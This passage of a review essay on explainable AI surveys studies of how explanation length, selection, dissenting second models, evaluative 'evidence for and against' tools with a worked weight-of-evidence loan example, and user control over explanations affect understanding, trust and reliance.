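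Some of the gain over the group that had only the explanation may come from extra time, since that group spent about 10 minutes on the study and the others about 16. This is less of a concern when comparing the two chatbots, whose users took almost equally long. The online experiment had no group with the first conversational explainer, so the evidence that choosing a suitable explanation is not enough comes from only nine interviews. The questions also tested whether people read an explanation correctly, which doesn't guarantee better decisions about loans.

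Users' questions support the claim that they don't know what an explanation lacks. A language model classified 77.5% of these questions as going beyond the explanation on the screen.

### How much to show

A system could also help by showing less. To study information overload, Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado (2022), in *Explanations that backfire*, asked 573 people to judge AI decisions about which patients to treat first or which offenders would reoffend. Participants saw no explanation, an opaque one, a simple one or a detailed one. Simple explanations improved trust and understanding more than detailed ones did. Overload is a plausible cause, but the simple versions may also have strengthened the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do.

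*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) tested explanations of the data behind an AI system with 32 participants. The explanations were either summarised or detailed. Some versions showed everything at once, while others used step-by-step (progressive) disclosure, which Nielsen's *Progressive Disclosure* defines as showing the most important options first and the specialised ones when the user asks. The detailed versions raised cognitive load, but they also raised trust and perceived understanding, and participants preferred them. Step-by-step disclosure did not reliably reduce the load, though participants felt they learned more with it.

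The detailed versions imposed a moderate load of 3.5 out of 7. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, worry more about the high ratings. Participants skipped parts of the detailed text, so they may have felt they understood the system better than they did. The researchers tried to test understanding by asking for critiques of the system, but they consider this a limited measure because people can draw different, equally defensible conclusions from the same facts.

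In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians classified ten images without AI, then did four rounds of ten with it. In the first of these rounds, the AI gave only its diagnosis. The second round added a probability for each diagnosis, the third added the location of the tumour, and the fourth added separate areas of high and low confidence. Accuracy was about 74% with the diagnosis alone and seven percentage points lower in both the third and fourth rounds. The clinicians also took longer in the fourth round and found the AI's suggestions harder to understand.

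Clinicians did better in every AI round than in the round without AI, so the extra detail reduced the benefit but didn't cancel it. However, everyone went through the rounds in the same order, so fatigue could also explain the worse results towards the end. It is also unclear whether the detail overloaded them. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a companion paper on the same 28 people, reports that mental demand did not change significantly and that stress rose significantly only in the third round.

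Other studies suggest that explanations usually help, or at least don't add to users' mental load. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, covers 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions, and 23 of them reported better diagnoses. In some of these, the improvement came from AI advice and explanations together, so the results don't show what the explanations added. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports a study in which 213 people worked with an algorithm that searches for good settings. Adding an explanation lowered their mental demand and effort, and which of three formats they saw made no difference.

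Length alone therefore seems a poor guide to what a system should leave out. The filter for film reviews and the contrastive explanations both remove material based on what a reader is likely to want or get wrong. A summary that shortens everything equally may drop the fact that would have corrected a reader's mistake.

### Selection and steering

A system that selects explanations can also steer people. Suppose the lender sells a product for paying off debts. Its interface could show every refused applicant the counterfactual about debt and never the ones about income or late payments. Each statement would be true, and the applicant would have no reason to suspect anything. Anik and Bunt describe other researchers' distinction between dark patterns, which designers create to manipulate users, and pitfalls, which arise by accident.

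Selection can also mislead by accident. If the lender's model also scored the applicant's postcode, and most loan officers thought postcodes irrelevant, a filter trained on their opinions would play down a feature that should alarm them. Lai and colleagues recognise that hiding features makes an explanation less faithful, so they greyed words out instead. Even so, their filter made people feel they understood the AI better, although the AI had not changed.

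The contrastive explanations have a similar weakness, because they always support the AI's choice. Buçinca and colleagues made their simulated AI wrong on about four of the 14 tasks. On those tasks the alternative in the explanation was also wrong, so participants could not get the right answer by choosing between the two.

Supporters reply that the selection is only a default that users can override. The greyed-out words remain readable, and step-by-step disclosure keeps the rest one click away. The Navigator leaves the original explanation on the screen and lets users ask any question. Supporters can add that a menu still involves selection, since a designer decides what goes on it and users may then pick only the explanation they like.

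This reply is in tension with the rest of the case, because if newcomers can't tell what an explanation lacks, they will often not know when to override a default. The option to override protects an auditor who already suspects a problem with postcodes much better than it protects an applicant who has never heard of one. For the applicant, it matters more that the interface shows when it has set something aside, for example by greying it out. None of the experiments on these four designs gave users a default that served someone else's interest, so they can't show how often people would notice and override one.

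## The case for showing explanations that support different answers

Most explanations of an AI's answer don't mention an alternative. Buçinca and colleagues' contrastive explanations do, but only to explain why the AI's choice is better. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) treat an explanation as an argument for one answer and compare the person who decides to a judge. A judge who heard only the prosecution would convict too often, even if every statement were true. Courts also hear the defence, and Reingold and colleagues regard presenting both sides as a matter of due process. By the same reasoning, a loan officer who reads why the model refused an applicant should also read the case for approving them.

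The comparison would matter less if people could allow for the side they haven't heard. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested this in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*. Students read neutral background on six legal disputes and estimated how many of 20 jurors, who had all read both sides' arguments, had voted for the plaintiff. One group also read both sides' arguments, while another read only one side's in some disputes. The arguments added no facts to the background, and the researchers kept reminding the second group that the jurors had seen more.

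Students who read only the plaintiff's argument expected 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, those who read only the defendant's expected 9.5, and those who read both expected 11.3. Students who read only one side were also slightly more confident in their estimates than those who read both. The bias was largest when the two sides were about equally persuasive, which is also when a decision maker most needs help.

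Prompting people to consider the other side may bring much of the benefit of showing both sides without a second explanation. In a further experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked some students to rate the probable strength of the arguments they had not seen before estimating the vote. This cut the gap between the two one-sided estimates from 7.1 votes to 2.7.

### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

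*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two friends who help with difficult decisions. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives evidence for and against it, and never gives an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

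Miller wants decision tools to work like Prudence, and calls this approach evaluative AI. The tool need not recommend anything. Instead, the user picks a hypothesis, meaning a possible answer such as a diagnosis, and asks for the evidence for and against it. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions:

1. The tool highlights three conditions as plausible, without naming a favourite.
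2. The doctor selects one of them, basal cell carcinoma.
3. The tool lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour).
4. The doctor examines other conditions in the same way, adds their own knowledge and decides.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Evaluative AI*, built a working version. The user uploads an image of a lesion and selects one of seven diagnoses. The tool then marks parts of the image that count for or against that diagnosis.

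Miller bases the design on research showing that experts tend to use intuition to arrive at a few likely options, then look for evidence about each. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. An ordinary explanation provides such evidence only when the user disagrees with the AI. If the user is wrong and the AI gives the same answer, the explanation supports the mistake.

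Evaluative AI lets users choose which answers to examine, in what order and when to stop. Unlike with a menu of explanations, users don't have to know that they should ask for counter-evidence. They still have to select the right hypothesis, however, and a doctor who never selects melanoma won't read the evidence for it. This matters less when there are only two possible answers, such as whether a borrower will default or repay, because evidence against one is evidence for the other.

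The user's control is limited because the tool still determines which hypotheses to highlight and what counts as evidence. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) proposes letting users add hypotheses and exclude irrelevant ones. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compares a balanced list for every answer with a variant that shows only the evidence against the answer the user prefers. This variant gives users less to read but also less say over what to examine.

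Miller acknowledges that this design creates work for users, who have no answer to accept and must read and compare several sets of evidence. In a house-price task in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a recommendation came with six pieces of evidence, one for each feature of the house. The evaluative version had 18, because it covered three price ranges. Miller expects that people will often prefer designs that take less effort, and he sees a real risk that they will ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations. He replies that they may engage more with a tool that leaves them in control and follows the way they already reason.

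He recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. A bank that screens thousands of credit card applications a day would keep using AI recommendations. Evaluative AI would be better suited to an officer considering one large business loan.

### Weighing the evidence

Giving both sides a hearing can make a weak case look as good as a strong one. To avoid this, a tool has to show how strong each piece of evidence is. One measure Miller suggests is the weight of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good popularised and Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, adapted to explain AI models. For a loan, the formula is:

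weight of evidence for default = ln [ P(evidence given default) ÷ P(evidence given repayment) ]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and P(evidence given default) is the share of defaulters for whom the evidence is true. A positive weight supports default and a negative one supports repayment.

Suppose that 40% of people who default had two late payments when they applied, compared with 10% of people who repay. The ratio is 4, so the weight is +1.39. Suppose the refused applicant also has a stable job, as do 30% of people who default and 60% of people who repay. This ratio is 0.5, so the weight is −0.69.

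Neither weight reflects the base rate, which is the share of all applicants who default. If the base rate is 20%, the odds of default before any evidence are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and their natural logarithm is −1.39. By Bayes' rule, adding the weights of evidence to this number gives the logarithm of the odds after the evidence.

| Item | Default | Repayment | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
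| Two late payments | 0.4 | 0.1 | +1.39 |
| Stable job | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.69 |
| Base rate | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.39 |
| Total | | | −0.69 |

A total of −0.69 means odds of 0.5, or one default for every two repayments, so the probability of default is one third. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 default. Of those 200, 80 had two late payments, and 24 of those 80 have a stable job. The other 800 applicants repay. Of those 800, 80 had two late payments, and 48 of those 80 have a stable job. So of the 72 applicants with two late payments and a stable job, 24 default, which is one third.

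A list of accurate reasons for and against is still misleading if it leaves out the base rate. The late payments and the job add up to +0.69, which suggests that default is twice as likely as repayment, when it is actually half as likely. In this example, the base rate counts against default exactly as strongly as the late payments count for it, so it belongs on the list. With the same two reasons, the probability of default would be about 10% if the base rate were 5%, and 67% if it were 50%.

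Alvarez-Melis and colleagues display the base rate next to the total weight of evidence, but seven of the ten machine-learning practitioners who tried their tool struggled with base rates. Most ignored them or used them incorrectly during the tutorial, although they later managed to answer questions for which base rates mattered.

Some evaluative tools avoid the problem by assuming that all answers are equally common. Le and colleagues trained their house-price model on equal numbers of cheap, medium and expensive houses, and they note that picking the answer with the largest total works only when the answers are equally common. The skin-lesion tool was trained on 1,000 examples of each diagnosis, some of them altered copies, although the rarest had only 75 images in a collection of about 10,000. A doctor who adds up the tool's evidence therefore gets an answer suited to a clinic where all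 seven conditions are equally common.

The sum also assumes that the items are independent given the outcome. In the loan example, among people who repay, those with late payments must be as likely as the others to have a stable job. If instead only 30% of repayers with two late payments have a stable job, the same share as among people who default, the job adds nothing once the officer knows about the late payments. The correct total is then 1.39 − 1.39 = 0, and the probability of default is 50% instead of one third. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) gives the general rule of calculating the weight of each new item among cases where the earlier items are true. This takes much more data, so tools often assume independence.

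When a model's inner workings are hidden, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate the probabilities from its predictions, not from real outcomes. "Evidence for default" then means evidence that the model would predict default. If the model is wrong, the evidence will tend to be wrong too, even though the tool never recommends anything.

Showing the total causes another problem, because users can treat a probability of default as a recommendation. Miller suggests that a tool might withhold probabilities to stop users fixating on the most likely answer. But then users have to combine the weights themselves, and many would forget the base rate. In the loan case there is a good argument for showing the total, because the decision also depends on the amounts at stake. If the lender would lose 10,000 on a default and earn 2,000 on a repaid loan, lending at a one-third risk of default loses 2,000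 on average. If a repaid loan earned 6,000, the lender would gain about 670 on average.

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for users to dispute the evidence itself. It would represent evidence and hypotheses as a network in which each item can support or attack others. Every item has a starting weight, and a formula updates its strength according to the items that support or attack it. If the officer learns that the applicant missed the two payments while in hospital, they can add this fact as an attack on the late payments. This weakens the late payments as evidence, and so weakens the case for default. With weights of evidence, the officer would have to estimate new probabilities.

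The network also ranks the hypotheses. Yin and colleagues describe this ranking as the system's preferences, not a final decision, but a user might treat the top answer as a recommendation. They assume the network is correct at the start and acknowledge that building a reliable one is a major obstacle. Users could also add misleading evidence, by mistake or on purpose. The proposal comes from a position paper, so nobody has yet tested whether people can use such a network well.

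### When a second model disagrees

A list of evidence for and against an answer usually comes from one model, which has already weighed both sides. Reingold and colleagues instead get the opposing argument from a second model that gave a different answer. They call this a dissenting explanation and report that it reduced overreliance in an experiment on one task.

In their definition, two models f and g make predictions f(x) and g(x) for a case x, and e(x, f) and e(x, g) are the explanations of those predictions. The second explanation dissents from the first whenever the predictions differ (f(x) ≠ g(x)). The definition works for any type of explanation.

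For example, the lender might have a second model that is the same as the first except that it subtracts only half a point for every 1,000 of debt. It gives the refused applicant 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 points and approves the loan. Its counterfactual, that it would have refused only if the debt had been above 30,000, is a dissenting explanation.

Two models can be about equally accurate but differ in their predictions or reasons, which is known as model multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, point out that an applicant who was refused a loan might have got one if the lender had chosen a different, equally good model. They want lenders to disclose such conflicts, because an explanation of the chosen model alone can make an arbitrary refusal seem justified.

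Dissent is only available when the models disagree, and their accuracy limits how often that can happen. If two models give different answers to the same case, at least one of them is wrong. Every disagreement therefore involves at least one error, and there can't be more disagreements than errors:

share of cases with disagreement ≤ error rate of f + error rate of g

The number of disagreements between two models equals their combined number of errors when there are only two possible answers and the models are never wrong on the same case. Each case that both get wrong adds two errors and no disagreement.

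Reingold and colleagues used a linear model and a neural network to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, with accuracies of 87% and 79%. If the models had never been wrong on the same review, they would have disagreed on 34% of reviews, the sum of their 13% and 21% error rates. They disagreed on 10%, or 32 reviews. Each shared error removes two disagreements, so both models were wrong on about 12% of reviews. On those, a user would have seen two models agree on the wrong answer.

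An interface has fewer chances to show a dissenting answer when its models are more accurate, since two models that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of cases. Agreement between models is weak reassurance, because models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes. When there are two possible answers, a less accurate second model is wrong in most of the disagreements. Taken at face value, the figures for the hotel reviews imply that the network was right in only about one disagreement in ten. The true share was probably higher, because the researchers found at least eight disagreements in which the linear model was wrong. The accuracies and the disagreements may therefore come from different samples.

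A larger pool of models more often includes one that gives a different answer. Marx and colleagues studied models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. One model that was 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. Among all models within 1% of the best one's accuracy, the choice of model affected the prediction for 44% of people.

But dissenting explanations aren't necessarily better when models disagree more often. Marx and colleagues also construct an example with 100 cases and four models, each of which is wrong on a different 25 cases. Any two models disagree on 50 cases, the most possible at that error rate. In every case, one model disagrees with the other three, so an interface could always show a dissenting explanation, but that explanation would always support the wrong answer.

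Developers can also train a model to disagree with another. Reingold and colleagues penalised a network for agreeing with the linear model. The two models then disagreed on 16.6% of reviews, up from 8.7%, but the network's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 80.7%. The researchers also retrained a network on a single review until its prediction for that review changed. This worked for roughly 80% of reviews and left overall accuracy at about 88%.

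With this method, a lender could present a case for approving almost every refused applicant, so the existence of such a case would reveal little about the applicant. When two similarly accurate models from ordinary training disagree about someone, that suggests the decision is close. But a model that the lender retrained to approve a particular applicant shows only that such a model is possible. Its explanation might still draw the officer's attention to something they had overlooked, but the interface would have to disclose how the lender obtained it.

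## Whether control improves understanding, or only the information that comes with it

In some experiments, people who could question and alter an explanation understood the model better than people who read a static one, as supporters of user control predict. In many of these experiments, though, the people with the interactive interface also saw more of the model's behaviour, so their higher scores may come entirely from the extra information.

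Suppose one loan officer reads that a refused applicant would have got the loan if their debt had been 15,000, while a second officer tries 20 different applicants in a "what if?" box. If the second officer then predicts the model's decisions better, they may have benefited from following up their own hunches, but they have also seen 20 more decisions than the first officer. A fairer comparison would give the first officer a printed list of the same 20 applicants and decisions. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, call this informational parity. Every group gets equivalent information, and the groups differ only in who decides what appears.

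### What the older experiments compared

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports the strongest early result in favour of interactive explanations. The study used a model that sorts applicants to a master's programme into four classes, from strong reject to strong accept. The model was linear, like the lender's points formula, but used 15 attributes. Some of the 199 crowdworkers browsed a fixed set of applicant profiles, and others could change any attribute of a profile and watch the decision update. Each kind of interface came in two versions, one of which included a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. A fifth group saw only a list of the attributes.

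Everyone then answered 12 questions, including whether a higher verbal or maths score would help an applicant more. The researchers hid the names of some attributes so that nobody could answer from what they already believed about universities. People who saw only the list got 4.6 questions right on average, and the table shows how many more the other groups got right.

| Interface | Extra correct answers out of 12 |
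|---|---|
| Fixed profiles | 0.55 (not significant) |
| Fixed profiles with chart | 1.34 |
| Adjustable profile | 2.31 |
| Adjustable profile with chart | 2.87 |

On average, people with an adjustable profile answered about two more questions correctly than people with fixed profiles. They also rated their understanding half a point higher on a seven-point scale and took 4.75 minutes longer. Trust did not differ among the five groups. Some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making such a decision, however reliable it seemed.

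The chart gave people more information but no control, and it raised scores by about one question, so information helped. The larger gain from adjustable profiles is harder to interpret, because people who could try any input saw decisions that the fixed profiles didn't contain and also spent more time looking. Adjustable profiles helped only slightly less with the chart (about 1.5 questions) than without it (about 1.8), which favours control. The chart already showed how the model reached each decision, so the gain should have shrunk more if it came only from seeing extra examples.

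Two later experiments by Bove and colleagues, as Kölmel and colleagues describe them, fit the idea that information matters most. In 2022, an interactive explanation of an insurance model, which only let people rank and display the relevant features, left them more satisfied but no better at the test. In 2023, people who could explore several counterfactuals for a loan decision had higher tested understanding, perceived understanding and satisfaction than people who saw one. Test scores may have risen only in the second experiment because its interface added facts about the model instead of mostly rearranging them, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

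Other results from the period concern decisions more than understanding. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), which covers three prediction tasks, interactive explanations made people rate the AI's help as more useful, but their performance improved little. The researchers suspect that interaction reinforced existing biases, which could happen if people mainly explore inputs that suit what they already believe. In a review of 48 studies, however, Bertrand and colleagues found that interactive explanations improved both perceived usefulness and the joint performance of people and AI, although they took longer. The results on mental load and overconfidence conflicted.

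Reviews can't remove a flaw that many of their studies share, and according to Kölmel and colleagues, most earlier work either tested one interactive interface on its own or compared an interactive interface with a static one that often conveyed less. *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) had no group that received counterfactuals without giving feedback, although Kölmel and colleagues cite it as evidence that counterfactuals with user feedback work better than those without it. The 70 participants analyzed played a game in which they had to find a healthy diet for an imaginary alien. Two groups set limits on the ingredients and received counterfactuals that respected those limits, each group from a different method. The third group got no explanation. Both explanation groups found better diets than the third, which shows that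 these explanations helped, but not that user feedback made them better.

### An experiment on control over counterfactuals

Kölmel and colleagues tried to vary control alone. They recruited 64 students from technical and engineering courses, most of whom knew little or nothing about XAI, for a laboratory study. The students had to work out which features drove a model's output. Each data point had five numerical features, labelled A to E, and a yes-or-no outcome, F. Only A, B and C affected the outcome, while D and E were related to each other. As in the admissions experiment, meaningless labels stopped people from relying on what they already knew.

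The students could open any of ten data points and press a button to get ten counterfactuals for it. They could do this as often as they liked for 30 minutes. The program searched for counterfactuals with a small weighted distance from the original, much as GAM Coach looks for easy changes. Five sliders set how readily the search would alter each feature, or barred it from altering a feature at all. The three groups differed in who moved the sliders:

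- In the fixed group, all sliders stayed at neutral and no feature could be barred.
- In the random group, the computer moved the sliders before each search. Each feature had a 15% chance of being barred, and the students could see the settings but not change them.
- In the user-controlled group, the students moved the sliders themselves.

The researchers expected the random group to learn most, because its members would see varied counterfactuals without having to choose settings. The final test was worth ten points. Students had to say which features affected the outcome, predict the outcome for three new data points, and pick the change most likely to reverse the outcome for two others.

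| Average | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Confidence about which features matter (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |

Test scores, confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly among the groups. The user-controlled group rated its understanding significantly lower than the fixed group did, and was more frustrated than either of the other groups. Mental demand was lowest in the fixed group. The NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, measured both frustration and mental demand.

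Control did change how people behaved. The researchers measured each student's exploration as the number of data points opened plus the number of sets of counterfactuals requested.

| Average | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data points opened plus sets requested | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Data points opened for each set requested | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Share of feature settings that barred a change | none | 14% | 33% |
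| Seconds spent on each data point | 65 | 114 | 52 |

Students with working sliders explored about twice as much as the fixed group but learned no more. The random group spent the longest on each data point and requested the most sets for it. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that these students were trying to find a reason behind the random settings. They think students in the user-controlled group often barred features from changing to simplify the task, since fewer changing features leave fewer explanations to compare.

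### How much the experiment rules out

Kölmel and colleagues' experiment had only about 21 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Judging by the spread of the scores, the true effect of user control compared with fixed settings could plausibly be between a loss of about 1.2 points and a gain of about 0.6. The gain from adjustable profiles in the admissions experiment would be about 1.7 points on a ten-point test. A benefit that large is unlikely in Kölmel and colleagues' task, but a benefit of half a point is quite possible.

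The task was also easy. All three groups averaged more than seven out of ten after half an hour, with only five features to sort out, so a better interface had little room to help. The researchers themselves call the setting too simple to compare with many real ones. (The published averages for the two kinds of prediction question seem to have changed places, since one of them is 2.45 for a kind with only two questions. The total scores don't depend on this.)

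A more basic problem is that the fixed group had less varied information. Its members could request as many sets as they liked, but always with neutral settings, so they never saw what the search returned when it had to leave a feature unchanged. The random and user-controlled groups did see varied settings, though not the same ones. This should have given an advantage over the fixed group to the user-controlled group, which had both control and more varied information, but it did no better. Because neither control nor varied information raised scores, the experiment can't show which of them produced the gains in earlier studies.

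In principle, the students could use their control to test which features mattered. Someone who suspected that D and E were irrelevant could bar changes to A, B and C and request counterfactuals. The search would probably have failed, because D and E can't change the outcome, and that failure would have confirmed the suspicion in one click. In the random group, this combination of barred features came up only about once in 300 requests. Perhaps few students thought of such a test, or perhaps they could find the answer just as easily by looking at which features kept changing.

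These sliders are an indirect way to test an idea. In the admissions experiment, people typed in a case and saw the decision, whereas here they adjusted a search and had to infer the model's behaviour from its results. Everyone in the laboratory also had the same goal, so the experiment could not show whether control helps by matching explanations to people's different questions. The result is evidence only against the other argument for control, that people learn by testing their own ideas, and it applies only to controls this indirect.

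### Feeling in control

Control could be worth having even if it taught people nothing, as long as they felt more in charge. In *Why should I trust you?*, Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2024) tested the simplest kind of control, an on-demand explanation. They built a website for a fictitious insurer that recommended car insurance, and 235 people tried it. Each person was assigned a 53-word or 398-word explanation, which either appeared automatically or opened only if they clicked a button marked "Read the explanation".

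People with the button reported more control over how the explanation appeared (3.33 versus 2.84). The researchers had also expected the button to make detailed explanations more helpful, but found that it made them less helpful.

| Average perceived understanding | 53 words | 398 words |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation appears automatically | 3.62 | 3.88 |
| Explanation on demand | 3.64 | 3.59 |

Detail raised perceived understanding only when the explanation appeared by itself. Here, people with a button may have read less than people who found 398 words already on the screen, because they could leave the button alone or close the text early. The researchers collected ratings but did not test understanding, so the lower rating could mean that people understood less or that they judged their understanding more realistically.

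More information can also make people feel less in charge. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave 557 students, most of them studying business, a series of workplace decisions, each with an AI's recommendation. Half saw a brief recommendation, and the other half saw six to eight points supporting it. The students could not choose how much to see. After each decision, they rated their sense of autonomy, including whether the decision would feel like their own. Those who saw the detailed reasons averaged 3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the others.

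The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it was significant in only two of the six scenarios that the researchers tested separately. It also did not appear in the final questions about working with AI in general. Students who scored high on openness to experience felt slightly more autonomous with detailed reasons (3.95 versus 3.89). Margondai and colleagues recommend that designers show summaries by default and let users decide how deep an explanation goes, but they did not test such an interface.

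The two experiments suggest that letting users call up more reasons has opposing effects on perceived control. Having the choice tends to raise the feeling of control, but the longer argument for the AI's answer may lower it. To measure the effect of the choice, researchers have to hold the length of the argument constant.

Control over the decision itself may matter more to people than control over the explanation. *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* (Westphal, Vössing and colleagues, 2023) describes three experiments in which some users could adjust the system's recommendations, as a bank officer might lower a suggested credit limit from 8,000 to 7,000. These users trusted the system more, felt they understood it better and complied more with its recommendations. Explanations helped people retrace the system's reasoning but also made the task more complex, and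 whether they were useful overall depended on the person's ability to handle complex tasks.

If an officer can edit both the explanation and the recommendation on the same screen, a rise in trust may come from control over the recommendation. Ratings of understanding can also be weak evidence that users understand a system. Users who could change a number felt that they understood the system better, even though that ability doesn't teach anyone how the system produced the number.

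### A dashboard against a conversation

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closer to comparing interfaces that offer the same information. Participants judged ten loan applications with 11 features each, first on their own and then with advice from an AI that was right on 70% of them. One group saw only the advice. A second also had a dashboard with a tab for each of five explanation methods, including SHAP, a counterfactual method and a "what if?" tool. A third could get the same five explanations by choosing questions from a list in a scripted conversation.

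A fourth group had the scripted conversation with an addition, inspired by Miller's evaluative AI, that steered people towards the three features they had named as most important in their own first decision. These four groups contained 245 people. *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, a master's thesis by Aishwarya (2023), reported no significant difference between the dashboard and the conversation in understanding, trust or reliance. Later, He and colleagues added a fifth group of 61, who could type any question to a language model that ran the five methods and wrote up the results.

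| Average | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted conversation | Conversation about own criteria | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Decisions that match the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
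| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |

He and colleagues say in their abstract that the conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was significant in their tests. People who received explanations did rate the AI higher on understandability and predictability, one of the study's three trust scales, than people who received only advice. Steering towards people's own criteria made no significant difference to trust or reliance.

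The effect on reliance was much larger. When the AI was wrong, people with advice alone stuck to a correct first answer 57% of the time. People with any of the four explanation interfaces did so less than 30% of the time, and those with the language model only 11%. People with explanations also accepted more of the right advice, so accuracy hardly changed. Lakkaraju and colleagues want trust to rise only when the model is trustworthy, but these interfaces did not help people tell good advice from bad.

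The experiment can't show that control caused this, however, because everyone who got explanations could choose among them, and no group received the same five explanations in a static form. Conversations also took far longer than using the dashboard, and people in the conversations had to look at two or more kinds of explanation before moving on.

To test understanding, He and colleagues asked people which three features had most influenced their own decisions, and compared the answers with the SHAP ranking of what mattered to the model. The only difference in measured understanding was that the group using the language-model interface, which gave the most freedom, matched the ranking significantly less well than the other explanation groups. This is an odd measure of understanding, because someone who knows exactly what the model relies on but disagrees with it would score badly. Still,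 the result makes the group's behaviour more puzzling, since these people followed the AI's wrong advice most often while giving reasons least like the AI's.

Smaller studies can't establish how control affects trust. Sunny's *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* reports average trust of 4.22 out of 5 with interactive explanations and 2.98 with none, again in a loan task. But it had only 15 participants across four kinds of explanation, so each average comes from about four people.

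### The illusion of explanatory depth

Kölmel and colleagues and He and colleagues both explain their results with the illusion of explanatory depth, which Rozenblit and Keil described in 2002. People under this illusion overestimate how well they understand something. One plausible cause is that they judge their understanding by how easily they can follow an explanation, and following one is easier than working out what it implies for a new case.

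An interactive explanation could weaken or strengthen users' illusion of understanding. Users of a "what if?" box will discover a mistaken idea about the model only if they try a case that contradicts it, and a fluent conversation may make people feel they understand the model when they don't.

In Kölmel and colleagues' experiment, the group with the least control felt that it understood the most. The researchers connect this with a finding they attribute to Chromik and Butz, that the illusion of understanding can get worse when people see less of a system. This is a reasonable guess, but the results don't show that the fixed group overestimated its understanding. Its members rated their understanding at 4.27 out of 7 and scored 7.73 out of 10, slightly higher than any other group. The students with sliders may equally have underestimated theirs. They scored nearly as well but rated their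 understanding at only 3.05, after half an hour of being frustrated by the controls.

In the loan experiment, the evidence for the illusion is that people who gave higher ratings for understanding, trust and usefulness also tended to follow more wrong advice. An illusion would produce that pattern, but so would a persuasive explanation that people understood well, or a general inclination to trust machines, which He and colleagues found to be associated with both trust and reliance. Ratings can also understate understanding. With the admissions model, people who saw the bar chart scored higher but did not feel that they understood more, perhaps because the chart made them aware of how complicated the model was, as Cheng and colleagues suggest.

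Subtracting a test score from a rating of 1 to 7 can't show who is overconfident, because the two have no common unit. Researchers could instead ask people, just before the test, how many of the ten questions they expect to get right. Someone who expects nine and gets six has overestimated by three. Asking again after the test, before revealing the score, would show whether trying to use the knowledge had corrected the overestimate.

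### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could separate the effect of control from the effect of information by pairing participants, a method psychologists call yoking. One person in each pair explores the model freely while the computer records every input, setting and explanation. The other person sees the same recording, in the same order and for the same time, but can't influence it. Any difference in their test scores comes from having control.

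Two more groups would make the result useful for designers. One would read a static explanation of each case, and the other would see a sequence the system chose to be as informative as possible, such as the search with A, B and C barred. Comparing the paired viewers with the static group would measure the benefit of the extra information. Comparing the system's sequence with free exploration would test the claim that a system chooses better than users do.

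The viewers might pay less attention than the people with the controls, so the study could require everyone to predict each result before it appears. The model should be hard enough that the static group gets only about half of the questions right, and the test should include new cases and a second round a week later. Half of the participants would all get the same task. The rest would each play an applicant, a loan officer or an auditor, with questions and a test suited to that role.

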